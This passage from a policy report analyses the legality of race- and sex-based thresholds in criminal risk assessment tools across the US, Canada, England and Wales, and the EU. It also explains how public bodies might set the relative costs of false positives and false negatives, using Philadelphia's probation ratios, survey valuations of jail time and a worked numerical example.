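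A rule that doesn't mention race gets strict scrutiny only if officials adopted it because of its racial effect, and not merely in spite of it. A uniform threshold is therefore legally safe even where, as in Broward County, it wrongly flags Black defendants who did not reoffend far more often than white defendants who did not. Hellman argues that designers could also lawfully aim for the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and accept that flags would be less reliable for one group than another. This permission is of limited use because the direct way to equalize the ratios is to set a different threshold for each race, and designers who ruled that out would have to rely on their choice of inputs.

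### Race in the prediction and race in the threshold

Hellman gives the example of a tool that labels white people high risk at a score of 6 and Black people at a score of 8. She agrees with the common view that this would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. But she thinks officials may sometimes use race to decide which facts should count in predicting a person's risk.

Suppose unstable housing predicts rearrest among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A tool with a separate track for each race could then count housing only for white defendants. If two defendants with unstable housing have files that differ only in race, the tool might put the white defendant's risk at 36 percent and the Black defendant's at 30 percent. A court with a single threshold of 33 percent would detain only the white defendant. A court with thresholds of 25 percent for white defendants and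 33 percent for Black defendants might make the same two decisions, but it would believe the two defendants were equally risky. The court with two tracks can argue that it applied one threshold to its best estimate for each person, and an auditor can check those estimates against later arrests.

Hellman argues that using two tracks may not amount to disparate treatment because the tracks, though they use different facts, apply the same test of relevance to both groups. Disparate treatment is the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. She also notes that courts do not review every racial classification strictly. Governments constantly collect racial data, and the one federal trial court that considered a challenge to the census's racial categories did not rule against them. Courts have also accepted some classifications that involve no generalization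 about race, such as when police search for a suspect using a witness's description of the suspect's race.

Neither comparison fits a risk tool well. A census answer has no consequences for the person who gives it, while a track can determine whether a defendant goes to jail. The two-track tool also relies on a generalization about race, even if it is an accurate one. Hellman wrote in 2020, before the Supreme Court insisted in the Harvard decision that equal protection must mean the same thing for people of every color. Her view of predictions is a serious argument, but courts have yet to endorse it. Racial thresholds have much less legal support, although the legal scholar Jason Bent argued in 2020 that some uses of race in algorithms might survive strict scrutiny. Hellman objects to Bent's term for them, "algorithmic affirmative action", because she wants to use race to make predictions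 more accurate, not to give anyone an advantage.

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie aim to remove the influence of race from predictions. They found that all the commonly used criminal-justice tools exclude race, and many also exclude employment and education. But almost every remaining input is correlated with race, so a person's score can still partly reflect their race through those inputs, which Yang and Dobbie call a proxy effect. Excluding every correlated input would leave almost nothing to predict with, so they propose two other methods.

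The first, "colorblinding-inputs", includes race when fitting the model, so that the weight on each fact reflects what it predicts among people of the same race. The tool then scores everyone as if they had the average value for race. The second, "minorities-as-whites", fits the model on white defendants alone and applies it to everyone.

In an invented example, half of the defendants are Black. An earlier arrest raises the chance of rearrest from 20 to 30 percent for white defendants and from 30 to 40 percent for Black defendants. Seventy percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants have an earlier arrest.

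| Method | Score without an earlier arrest | Score with an earlier arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave race out | 23% | 37% |
| Colorblinding-inputs | 25% | 35% |
| Minorities-as-whites | 20% | 30% |

Within each race, an earlier arrest adds 10 points of risk. The tool that leaves race out adds 14, because an earlier arrest is also a sign that the defendant is Black. Both of Yang and Dobbie's methods bring the figure back to 10. In their tests on New York City pretrial data, both methods led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than the commonly used algorithms.

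Yang and Dobbie argue that their methods honor equal protection because nobody's score depends on their race. An opponent could reply that the designers still used race to build the tool, though officials would not need to know a defendant's race to score them. The methods also make the scores less accurate. In the example, Black defendants without an earlier arrest are rearrested 30 percent of the time but score only 25 or 20 percent. This is a fault if arrests measure crime fairly, but an advantage if heavier policing explains the extra 10 points. The methods change only the prediction and ignore what happens to people after they are flagged, so they cannot give more weight to a false positive that does more harm.

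### Could a racial threshold count as a remedy?

A public body that wanted a higher threshold for Black defendants would have to defend it as a remedy for discrimination. The Harvard decision left this defense open, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 29, 2026) shows how narrow it is.

Louisiana drew a second majority-Black congressional district because a federal judge had held that its earlier map, which had only one, probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that complying with the Act could be a compelling interest, but that the Act, correctly read, had not required the second district. He accepted that Louisiana had good reason to expect a court to impose such a district if it did not draw one itself, but the state still lost. A bail court that relied on its own reading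 of the research on later penalties would have a weaker justification.

Alito also restated the requirements for a remedy. The government must identify the specific discrimination and determine the extent of the injury. The body that draws the racial line must have strong evidence that its action is necessary. General discrimination in an industry or region is not enough, and neither are "the effects of societal discrimination".

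Neither case was about criminal justice, so applying them to risk thresholds requires inference. But a racial threshold seems to fail at every step. The gap the Sentencing Commission reports between Black and white men's sentences is an average across the federal system and does not identify any unlawful act. Even the best evidence for extra harm, from probation in North Carolina, concerns race-neutral rules that affected low-risk Black probationers more often. Without proof of intent, that is not a constitutional violation, so there would be no violation for a racial remedy to correct.

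The timing is also a problem, because a higher bail threshold would compensate for a penalty that a different court might impose later, while the remedies in these cases address discrimination that has already happened. Some defendants who benefited would never face the extra penalty. The threshold would hardly be necessary, because a state could change its probation rules or consider each defendant's circumstances.

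A county might more easily defend a separate threshold for Black defendants if a court had found that its judges sentenced them more harshly because of their race, and if the threshold were temporary and set to match the measured excess. But a judge would surely ask why the county had not shortened the sentences instead.

Alito added that old discrimination, and present disparities attributed to societal discrimination, deserve "much less weight". That instruction concerned voting claims, though the same majority would probably treat sentencing statistics with similar caution. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, opens with an imagined state where a history of racial discrimination still shapes where people live and how they vote. Her view of disparities is much closer to the argument for group weights, but it got only three votes.

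### Unequal effects without a racial line

Until recently, federal law also gave officials a reason to worry about unintended racial gaps. A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, including many police forces, courts and probation departments. Justice Department regulations under Title VI went further and barred recipients from using methods that had a discriminatory effect. The department could therefore have challenged a risk tool that wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than white defendants.

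President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), called for ending disparate-impact liability wherever possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Department of Justice (2025) then repealed the disparate-impact parts of its regulations, effective December 10, 2025. It argued that the threat of liability pushes organizations to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution forbids.

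The repeal may have changed little in practice. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under these regulations, and the department described its own enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". The loss of a paragraph on affirmative action may matter more to supporters of group weights. It required recipients that had discriminated to overcome the effects, and allowed recipients without such a history to take affirmative action too. That paragraph came closer than any other part of the regulations to permitting a race-conscious threshold, though it could not have overridden the Constitution.

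Auditors can still compare outcomes by race. The department kept a rule that recipients should have racial data available, and it accepts that unequal outcomes can help prove intentional discrimination. A county that learned of a large gap in false positives and kept its tool because of that gap would still be breaking the law.

The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the executive branch legal advice, has since applied the same reasoning to employment, concluding in an opinion of June 9, 2026, that federal disparate-impact guidelines for employers were unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the underlying statute or end claims by private citizens or under state law.

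California has gone in the opposite direction. Its Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. When the legislature passed the act, it criticized *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia death sentence despite a study showing that killers of white victims were much more likely to be sentenced to death. The Court required proof of discrimination in the defendant's own case. One way to bring a challenge under the California act is to show that courts in the county impose longer sentences for the same offense more often on people of the defendant's race than on similar defendants of other races. Prosecutors can answer with race-neutral reasons for the difference. A later law extended the act in stages to older cases.

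The act addresses excess punishment directly, so it could reduce the extra harm that a higher threshold is meant to offset. It does not authorize racial thresholds. It protects defendants of every race, so a white defendant given a longer sentence because of a lower threshold could probably invoke it. The act may also face a federal challenge, because Executive Order 14281 directs the attorney general to look for constitutional defects in state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

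### Sex and *State v. Loomis*

Courts review distinctions by sex less strictly than distinctions by race. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a government must show that the distinction serves an important objective and is substantially related to it. Oklahoma had let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited figures showing about 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women. The Court found this too weak a basis for restricting all young men.

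A real statistical difference between the sexes is therefore not always enough to justify treating them differently. The case for using sex in risk tools is stronger, because the differences are larger and bear directly on what the tools predict. Among people COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, the rearrest rates of men and women differed by 13 percentage points. Hellman cites a warning from Jennifer Skeem and colleagues that tools that ignore sex may overestimate women's risk, but regards the law as unclear.

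The leading case on the use of sex in risk tools is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting, and the judge referred to his COMPAS score in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the tool considered sex. The parties disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men.

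The court saw no need to settle this. It accepted that ignoring sex would cause a tool to misclassify both men and women, and concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not apply the test from *Craig v. Boren*. The decision is good authority that due process allows sex-specific predictions, but it supports them only indirectly under equal protection.

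The court did limit how judges use the scores. A COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and reports that contain one must carry written warnings, including one that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

*Loomis* offers less help to a court that wants a higher threshold for women because detention harms them more. In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), the US Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law under which only husbands could be ordered to pay alimony. The state said it wanted to help needy wives, but its courts already held hearings on each couple's finances and could identify need directly. Bail hearings also deal with individuals, so a court worried about children losing their mother could ask whether the defendant is raising children alone instead of relying on the defendant's sex.

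### Canada

Canadian law has a different idea of equality, one that sometimes requires treating groups differently. Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality but expressly protects programs meant to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups. In *R. v. Kapp* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on that protection to uphold a fishing license that gave three Indigenous bands exclusive access to a salmon fishery for 24 hours.

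Since 1996, Canada's Criminal Code has told judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this provision in *R. v. Gladue* (1999), when Indigenous people made up about 3 percent of the population and 12 percent of federal prisoners. It held that a judge must consider the background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous person to court, such as poverty and family breakdown, and the kinds of sentence that may suit that person's heritage. The court denied that this meant an automatic reduction, and it left Gladue's own three-year sentence for killing her partner in place. In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), it rejected the criticism that the principle amounts to a discount based on race.

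A similar duty has applied to bail since December 2019. Under section 493.2 of the Criminal Code, a judge must pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous defendants, and of defendants from other vulnerable groups that are overrepresented in the justice system and disadvantaged in obtaining release. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to the argument for group weights, because group membership triggers the duty and Parliament gave the group's disadvantage as the reason. But the law contains no numbers, and the judge considers each person's circumstances, so two Indigenous defendants with the same risk could get different decisions.

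*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerns the accuracy of the scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to estimate risk, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating. To keep using them, it had to research whether they were less accurate for Indigenous people.

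Ewert's constitutional claims failed for lack of evidence. He had shown that the tools might be biased, but not that they overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The decision requires an agency to check calibration in each group but does not address setting different thresholds. A fixed higher threshold for Indigenous defendants remains untested. It would have a better chance under the Charter than under the American Constitution, but *Gladue* requires courts to consider individual circumstances, which would count against any automatic rule.

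### England and Wales

In England and Wales, the recent dispute was about who should get a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offender's background and risk for the judge. The Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, drafted a guideline to take effect on April 1, 2025. It listed groups of offenders for whom a report would normally be necessary, including women, young adults, pregnant people, and anyone from an ethnic, cultural or faith minority.

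A report can lead a judge to choose a community sentence over prison, though it does not entitle anyone to a lighter sentence. Robert Jenrick, the opposition's justice spokesman, called the guideline "two-tier justice". The Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, also opposed it and asked the Council to change it. The Council refused, arguing that judges needed more information about groups with unequal outcomes. It suspended the guideline the day before it was due to start, when the government was about to introduce a bill to block it.

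The Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025, which became law in June, bars guidelines about pre-sentence reports from referring to an offender's personal characteristics, which include race, religion or belief, and cultural background. The act restricts the Sentencing Council but not individual judges, who must still get a report whenever they think one is necessary. A judge can order one for a minority defendant because of that person's circumstances.

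Parliament would not accept racial categories in deciding whom to find out more about, so it is very unlikely to accept them in deciding whom to detain. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public authority that treats someone worse because of race commits direct discrimination, and it generally cannot defend itself by showing that the policy was proportionate. The act allows "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, but this would probably not cover imprisoning a white person at a level of risk at which a Black person goes free. Judges are exempt from this part of the act when they decide cases, so the ban would apply more directly to prisons and probation. Their main reoffending score, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, already uses sex, along with age and criminal record.

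### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by how dangerous their use is. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a person's involvement in crime. Other tools that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk, and the act permits them under conditions. The act may not cover some simple checklists, because it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

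Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. They may process data on race for this purpose only when strictly necessary and under safeguards. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as criminal justice. The ban on prediction by profiling alone still applies.

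The act does not specify what threshold a court should use, and it does not explicitly forbid different thresholds for different groups. The obstacle to racial thresholds is an older law, the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice, which prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data. Sensitive data includes racial or ethnic origin but not sex. A government could argue that a higher threshold based on measured harm is not discrimination, but it would need to convince the courts that the harm was real and that no less drastic measure would work.

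### What remains lawful

Officials who accept the argument from unequal harm can still act on much of it without using race. The table's entries are judgments about how courts would probably rule, since few of these measures have been tested in court.

| | Higher threshold by race | Sex-specific scale | Weights based on individual circumstances | Race-neutral change that narrows gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
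| United States | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably lawful if the data support it | Lawful | Lawful, with some risk if race was the motive |
| Canada | Untested; best chance for Indigenous people | Probably lawful if validated | Lawful, and partly required for Indigenous people | Lawful |
| England and Wales | Very probably unlawful for prisons and probation | In use | Lawful | Lawful |
| European Union | Probably unlawful | Possible if justified by accuracy | Lawful, subject to data rules | Lawful, and may be required to prevent bias |

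In the United States, race-neutral changes are legally uncertain because of the rule on motive. If a state stopped counting minor drug arrests, or raised its threshold for everyone from 0.25 to 0.33, it might release more Black defendants without mentioning race. Hellman thinks neutral rules adopted to help a disadvantaged group will probably escape strict scrutiny, since the Supreme Court used to encourage universities to look for them. The ACLU (2023), a civil liberties group, likewise reads the Harvard decision as still allowing colleges to make race-neutral efforts.

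In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia, although parents argued that officials had adopted it to change the school's racial balance. The Supreme Court refused to hear the parents' appeal in 2024, over a dissent by Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas, and so left the point undecided. A state that changed the inputs to its risk assessment would be safest if it could show a reason unrelated to race, for example that minor drug arrests add little to the prediction of violence.

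Weights based on a person's own circumstances are safer still. The ACLU notes that colleges may consider how experiences with race have affected an applicant, as long as they judge the applicant as an individual. By the same reasoning, a judge could hear evidence that a particular defendant would lose custody of a child, or would probably plead guilty to a weak charge just to get out of jail. If officials scored such facts by computer, the score would need checking too. In the EU, the scoring system might count as high-risk, and in Canada, the duty of accuracy in *Ewert* would apply if the prison service relied on the score.

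## How would a public body choose the weights?

A public body would need to choose numbers whether the weights depend on race, arrest history or sole care of a child. It would first specify the decision the weights apply to. It would then list the people harmed by each kind of error, estimate those harms and convert them to one scale. After that, it would need to decide who has the authority to set the ratio between the weights, publish the result and set a date to review it.

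Most agencies have never deliberately chosen weights. Richard Berk, in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions*, observed that parole forecasters had almost universally treated false positives and false negatives as equally serious without saying so. Software encourages this. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that scikit-learn, a widely used programming package, gives every outcome a weight of 1 unless the programmer changes it. Russell also scanned validation reports, which test how well a tool predicts, and found that they mostly give a single measure of overall accuracy. One report, on a youth assessment in Hennepin County, does not mention false positives or false negatives at all. Equal weights imply a threshold of 0.50, so someone with a 45 percent chance of committing a murder would be released, which hardly anyone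 would choose on purpose.

### The decision and the people it harms

A public body needs to choose weights separately for each kind of decision. Wrongly flagging a person does far less damage if the flag leads to weekly meetings with a probation officer than if it leads to a month in jail, so the body cannot simply reuse its probation weights for bail. It also has to define reoffending, because failing to flag someone who goes on to commit murder is much worse than failing to flag someone who goes on to shoplift.

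A month of detention prevents only the crimes that the person would have committed in that month. New Mexico's rearrest figure of about 40 percent for the top risk category covers the whole case, which can last much longer. A court that applied this figure to a one-month detention would overestimate the crimes prevented.

Wrong predictions can harm defendants and victims, their families and neighborhoods, and the taxpayers who fund the jail. If Huq is right about the damage to families, the harm from correct detentions should be counted too.

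The body should count only the harm that the flag adds, and it should avoid counting a harm twice. If it measures the harm of jail by asking people how bad a month there would be, their answers may already include losing a job, so adding job loss separately could count it twice.

### How Philadelphia chose its ratios

The best-documented choices of weights come from Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, which worked with Berk and others at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2005 the department was supervising about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 of them. It asked the university to forecast which people under supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so it could give those people more attention.

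Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, report asking officials in several conversations how bad each error would be. The officials were not much troubled by false positives, since the main loss would be the cost of more intensive services, which "might be a good idea regardless". When pushed for a number, they broadly agreed that a false negative was about ten times as bad as a false positive. A Bureau of Justice Assistance digest of the project gives the same reasoning, that a death outweighs a period of needlessly close supervision.

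Philadelphia's "10 to 1" weights a false negative ten times as heavily as a false positive. This report's cost ratio divides the false positive weight by the false negative weight, so Philadelphia's ratio is 0.1 and the matching threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

The researchers built the ratio into a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, by controlling how many murder cases each tree learned from. Of the 30,000 cases they used to build it, 322 led to a charge. A conventional regression flagged two people and missed 321 of the 322. The random forest flagged 1,901 people, of whom 137 faced a charge and 1,764 did not, and it missed 185. Berk and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the method's ability to find complicated patterns. The weights also matter, because a forecaster who weighed both errors equally would flag only people who were more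 likely than not to face a murder charge, and a probation department supervises very few of those. The researchers also tried ratios from 7 to 12, and none changed the results enough for officials to object.

In 2009 the department began using a broader tool for every new case. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, explain that "high risk" now meant a forecast of at least one serious offense within two years, such as murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. The department's leaders again chose a ratio of 10. After weeks of studying staffing and caseloads, they had concluded that they could handle about 15 percent of cases at the high-risk level, but the resulting model put far more people in that group. After several more attempts the ratio came down to 2.6. The model installed in November 2011 flagged 15.7 percent of the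 119,935 cases used to build it, although only 9.7 percent had led to a serious charge.

The leaders gave the same figure, 10, for missing any serious offense as the administrators had given for missing a murder, which suggests that it meant "much worse" and was not an estimate. The ratio fell to 2.6 because the department had too few officers, not because anyone had found that close supervision did more harm than they thought. The shortage also shaped the definition of high risk, since following people for five years, or including burglary, would have made the group too large.

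This argument has some merit. When officers are scarce, each false positive takes attention away from someone else. But that harm is separate from the harm to the person flagged, and it would shrink if the department hired more staff. A public body that adjusts its ratio for capacity should record how much of the change came from capacity, so that later readers don't mistake a staffing limit for a judgment about how much a wrong flag harms people.

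### Error counts are not costs

The figure of 2.6 is the number of false positives in the final model, 11,700, divided by the number of false negatives, 4,468. Barnes and Hyatt treat this as the relative weight of the two errors, but it is not the ratio in the threshold formula, because the number of each error also depends on how risk is distributed in the population.

In the earlier example of a score with two values, a court with one threshold made three false positives for every false negative in group A and fewer than one in group B. An agency that required the same ratio of errors in both groups would need a different threshold for each group, even if every error did the same harm.

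Error counts set limits on the cost ratio, provided the model flags the riskiest people first. In the 2011 model, 38 percent of those flagged went on to a serious charge, so the least risky person flagged had a risk of 38 percent or less. Flagging that person makes sense only if a false negative is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false positive. Among those not flagged, 4.4 percent went on to a serious charge, so the riskiest of them had at least that much risk. Leaving that person unflagged makes sense only if a false negative is at most 22 times as bad. The department's figure of 2.6 and its original figure of 10 both fall within these limits.

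The same reasoning applied to the murder forecasts gives a minimum ratio of about 13. The random forest therefore flagged people more readily than a ratio of 10 would justify, though its errors came out close to the 10 to 1 that officials had asked for. A public body can avoid this confusion by setting the threshold from the harms and accepting whatever error counts result.

A similar problem affects a proposal from Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. They would choose the classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of errors across groups,

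sum over groups of W × (α × FNR + β × FPR),

where W is the group's share of the population, FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates, and α and β are the costs of the two errors. They add a condition that the groups' false negative rates may differ only by a small tolerance, such as 5 percent, because exact equality is often impossible or costs too much accuracy. Wu and colleagues value the method partly because it brings the choice of error costs into the open. They suggest no figures for criminal justice, where they find the balance "inherently vague and tough" to strike.

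Their α and β are the same for every group, so a difference in harm has no place in the formula unless β varies between groups. The formula also adds up rates, and that has a side effect. In a group with base rate b, each false negative is divided by the number of reoffenders and each false positive by the number of people who would not reoffend. One false negative then counts α/b and one false positive counts β/(1 − b). Before the tolerance comes into play, flagging is worthwhile when

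p / (1 − p) > (β/α) × b / (1 − b).

If α and β are equal, each group's threshold is its base rate. In the example with base rates of 44 and 32 percent, the thresholds would be 0.44 and 0.32. Group A would get the higher threshold because its members reoffend more often, although nobody has shown that errors hurt them more. Multiplying FNR by b and FPR by 1 − b removes this dependence on the base rate and restores the ordinary threshold.

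The tolerance can also rule out weights based on harm. In the example of two groups with identical risks, thresholds of 0.33 and 0.50 produce false negative rates of 21 and 53 percent, a gap much larger than a 5-point tolerance allows. A body that wants both the tolerance and harm-based weights has to decide in advance which takes priority when they conflict.

### How bad is a month in jail?

Weighing detention against crime requires a common unit, and economists usually use money. They ask people what they would pay to avoid a burglary, for example, and treat the answer as the burglary's cost. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the legal scholars Megan Stevenson, Sandra Mayson, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth object that the answers depend on how much money people have. They instead ask people to compare the harms of detention and crime directly, a method they call relative harm valuation.

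American law lets a court detain an unconvicted person when the government's interest in safety outweighs that person's interest in liberty. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson interpret this bail standard as requiring that detention prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that courts may not discount the harm to the detained person, because the law also forbids punishing people before trial.

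In their online survey, people first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between options such as a month in jail or a burglary. Anyone who chose the month was offered a longer stay, such as a year, and after a few rounds each person named the jail time that would be exactly as bad as the crime. The questions all asked people about themselves because, as Stevenson explained in the UVA Law podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, people asked about a stranger in jail would assume the stranger had done something bad and care less.

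The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. A table that the blogger Carter copied from the study shows that answers varied enormously.

| Percentile of respondents | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| 50th | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
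| 75th | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, and the harm counts even when the detained person would have committed the assault, a court should detain someone for a month only if the assault is certain. If only the harm to people who would not have offended counts, the required probability falls to 50 percent. No existing tool can identify people at either level of risk. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which only 2.5 percent of the highest-risk defendants were arrested for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offense. Arrests undercount violent crime, but the true rate would have to be forty times higher to meet the median respondent's standard.

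Respondents who equated an assault with more time in jail would accept more detention. For someone at the 75th percentile, a month in jail is a sixth as bad as an assault, and the threshold is 17 percent. At the 90th percentile, the threshold is 2.4 percent, just low enough to justify detaining COMPAS's highest-risk group. So detaining people at that level of risk would be unjustified under a wide range of views about the value of liberty, though a court that agreed with the most jail-tolerant tenth of respondents could decide otherwise.

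Using the median was sensible because, unlike the average, it gives the same result whether people say how many months in jail are as bad as an assault or how many assaults are as bad as a month in jail. If the five answers for assault in the table came from five people, they would on average equate an assault with about ten months in jail, making a month about a tenth as bad as an assault. But if each person instead said how many assaults are as bad as a month in jail, the average would be about seven, making a month much worse than an assault.

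People may not be able to imagine what jail is like. The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* reports that nearly a third of the respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been a crime victim. The median answers in these groups were almost the same as the overall medians. The method also leaves out harm to families, fear in the neighborhood and public spending. Stevenson and Mayson expect both jail and crime to have such effects and doubt that including them would change the main result.

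A harder objection is that an arrested person isn't wholly innocent and so deserves less concern than a crime victim. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this intuition is strong, especially when the defendant has credibly threatened someone, but reply that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The objection is weakest for false positives, who by definition would not have harmed the people their detention was meant to protect.

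Answers to the questions about jail time hardly varied by race, gender or class, which is a reason to give the direct harm of jail the same weight in every group. Any difference between group weights would then have to come from later penalties, which those questions did not cover. Sex may be an exception. In Bambauer and Roth's similar survey about prison sentences, women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. The Inquest article leaves open whether policy should take such differences into account.

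### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a court is choosing thresholds for two groups, A and B. The groups might be races or, where the law forbids using race, people with long and short arrest records. Detaining a harmless person does 1 unit of direct harm in either group. It also adds a 25 percent chance of a later penalty, such as a longer sentence, which does 2 units of harm in group A and 4 in group B. A false negative does 3 units of harm in either group.

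| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 1 | 1 |
| Expected later harm | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |
| Cost of a false positive | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cost of a false negative | 3 | 3 |
| Cost ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Threshold | 1.5 / 4.5 = 0.33 | 2 / 5 = 0.40 |

The later penalty is twice as bad in group B, but a false positive does only a third more harm there overall, because the direct harm is the same in both groups and most people never face the later penalty. The threshold for group B therefore rises by 7 points.

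The weight given to a false negative affects the thresholds more than this difference between groups does. At 6 units, the thresholds for groups A and B would be 0.20 and 0.25, and at 1.5 units they would be 0.50 and 0.57. An error in estimating the harm of crime could therefore move both thresholds much further than the group weights move one of them. If crime does more damage in group B, so that a false negative there has a weight of 4 units, B's threshold is 2/6, or 0.33, the same as A's.

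If 1 unit is the harm of ten days in jail, a false negative weighted at 3 units corresponds to a serious assault, according to the survey's median respondent. Very few defendants could have a one-in-three chance of committing a serious assault within ten days, so a court that accepted this valuation would detain hardly anyone in either group. A court that detains more people must either consider jail much less harmful than the median respondent does or be counting harms that the survey left out.

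The table also counts the later penalty only for false positives, which leaves out Huq's question of whether to count the harm to detained people who would have reoffended. If they deserve the ordinary later penalty but not the extra half unit that group B bears, correctly detaining someone in B prevents 3 units of harm and causes half a unit of undeserved harm. The net harm from a false negative in B then falls to 2.5, and the threshold rises to 2/4.5, or 0.44. Someone who objects to the whole later penalty would subtract 0.5 from the harm of a false negative in group A and 1 in group B. Someone who agrees with Stevenson and Mayson would also subtract the direct harm of jail.

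| Harm counted for detained people who would have reoffended | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Only B's extra later harm | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| All later harm | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| All later harm and the direct harm of jail | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The rows differ only in how much the suffering of a would-be offender counts, so no study of courts could show which row is right. Moving from the first row to the last raises group A's threshold by more than twice as much as the group weights raise B's in the first row. A public body that debated the weights for A and B at length but let a programmer choose the value for correct detentions would be leaving the programmer the choice with the larger effect.

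The other hidden choice is how to handle uncertainty. Suppose studies put the expected later harm in group B anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 units. A false positive there then does between 1.5 and 2.5 units of harm, and the threshold lies between 0.33 and 0.45. At the bottom of the range, a different threshold for group B is not justified. The uncertainty makes no difference for anyone in B with a risk below 0.33 or above 0.45, so the body could concentrate on the cases in between.

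If a public body only wants to minimize expected harm, it should use the average estimate. If 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, the average is 1 unit and the threshold is 0.40. But the body may want stronger evidence before treating equally risky people differently, in which case it would keep the threshold at 0.33 for both groups until the lower end of the range rose above 0.5. For Black defendants facing bail in the United States, the studies of Philadelphia and New York leave even the direction of the difference in doubt, so this rule would mean a uniform threshold. For low-risk Black probationers, the evidence from North Carolina might satisfy the rule, though the law would still prohibit a threshold based on race.

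### Who sets the ratio, and for how long

The 25 percent chance of a later penalty in the example is a question of fact, which researchers can answer and correct. The 3 units for a false negative and the choice of table row are judgments about how much people's suffering counts, and researchers have no special authority to make them. *Black Box Justice* (National Institute of Corrections, 2017), a notice about a profile of Berk, reports his warning that accuracy comes at the cost of fairness and that citizens must decide where justice lies.

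Judges know the cases, but they see one kind of error much more clearly than the other. Stevenson points out that when a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge may face bad press and occasionally lose the job, whereas nobody learns which detained people would have stayed out of trouble. Russell describes the same pressure on justice agencies, which may prefer many small harms to separate individuals over one large harm that the whole community feels. Philadelphia's probation department also had a conflict of interest, because the officials who set the ratio had to manage the caseload it produced.

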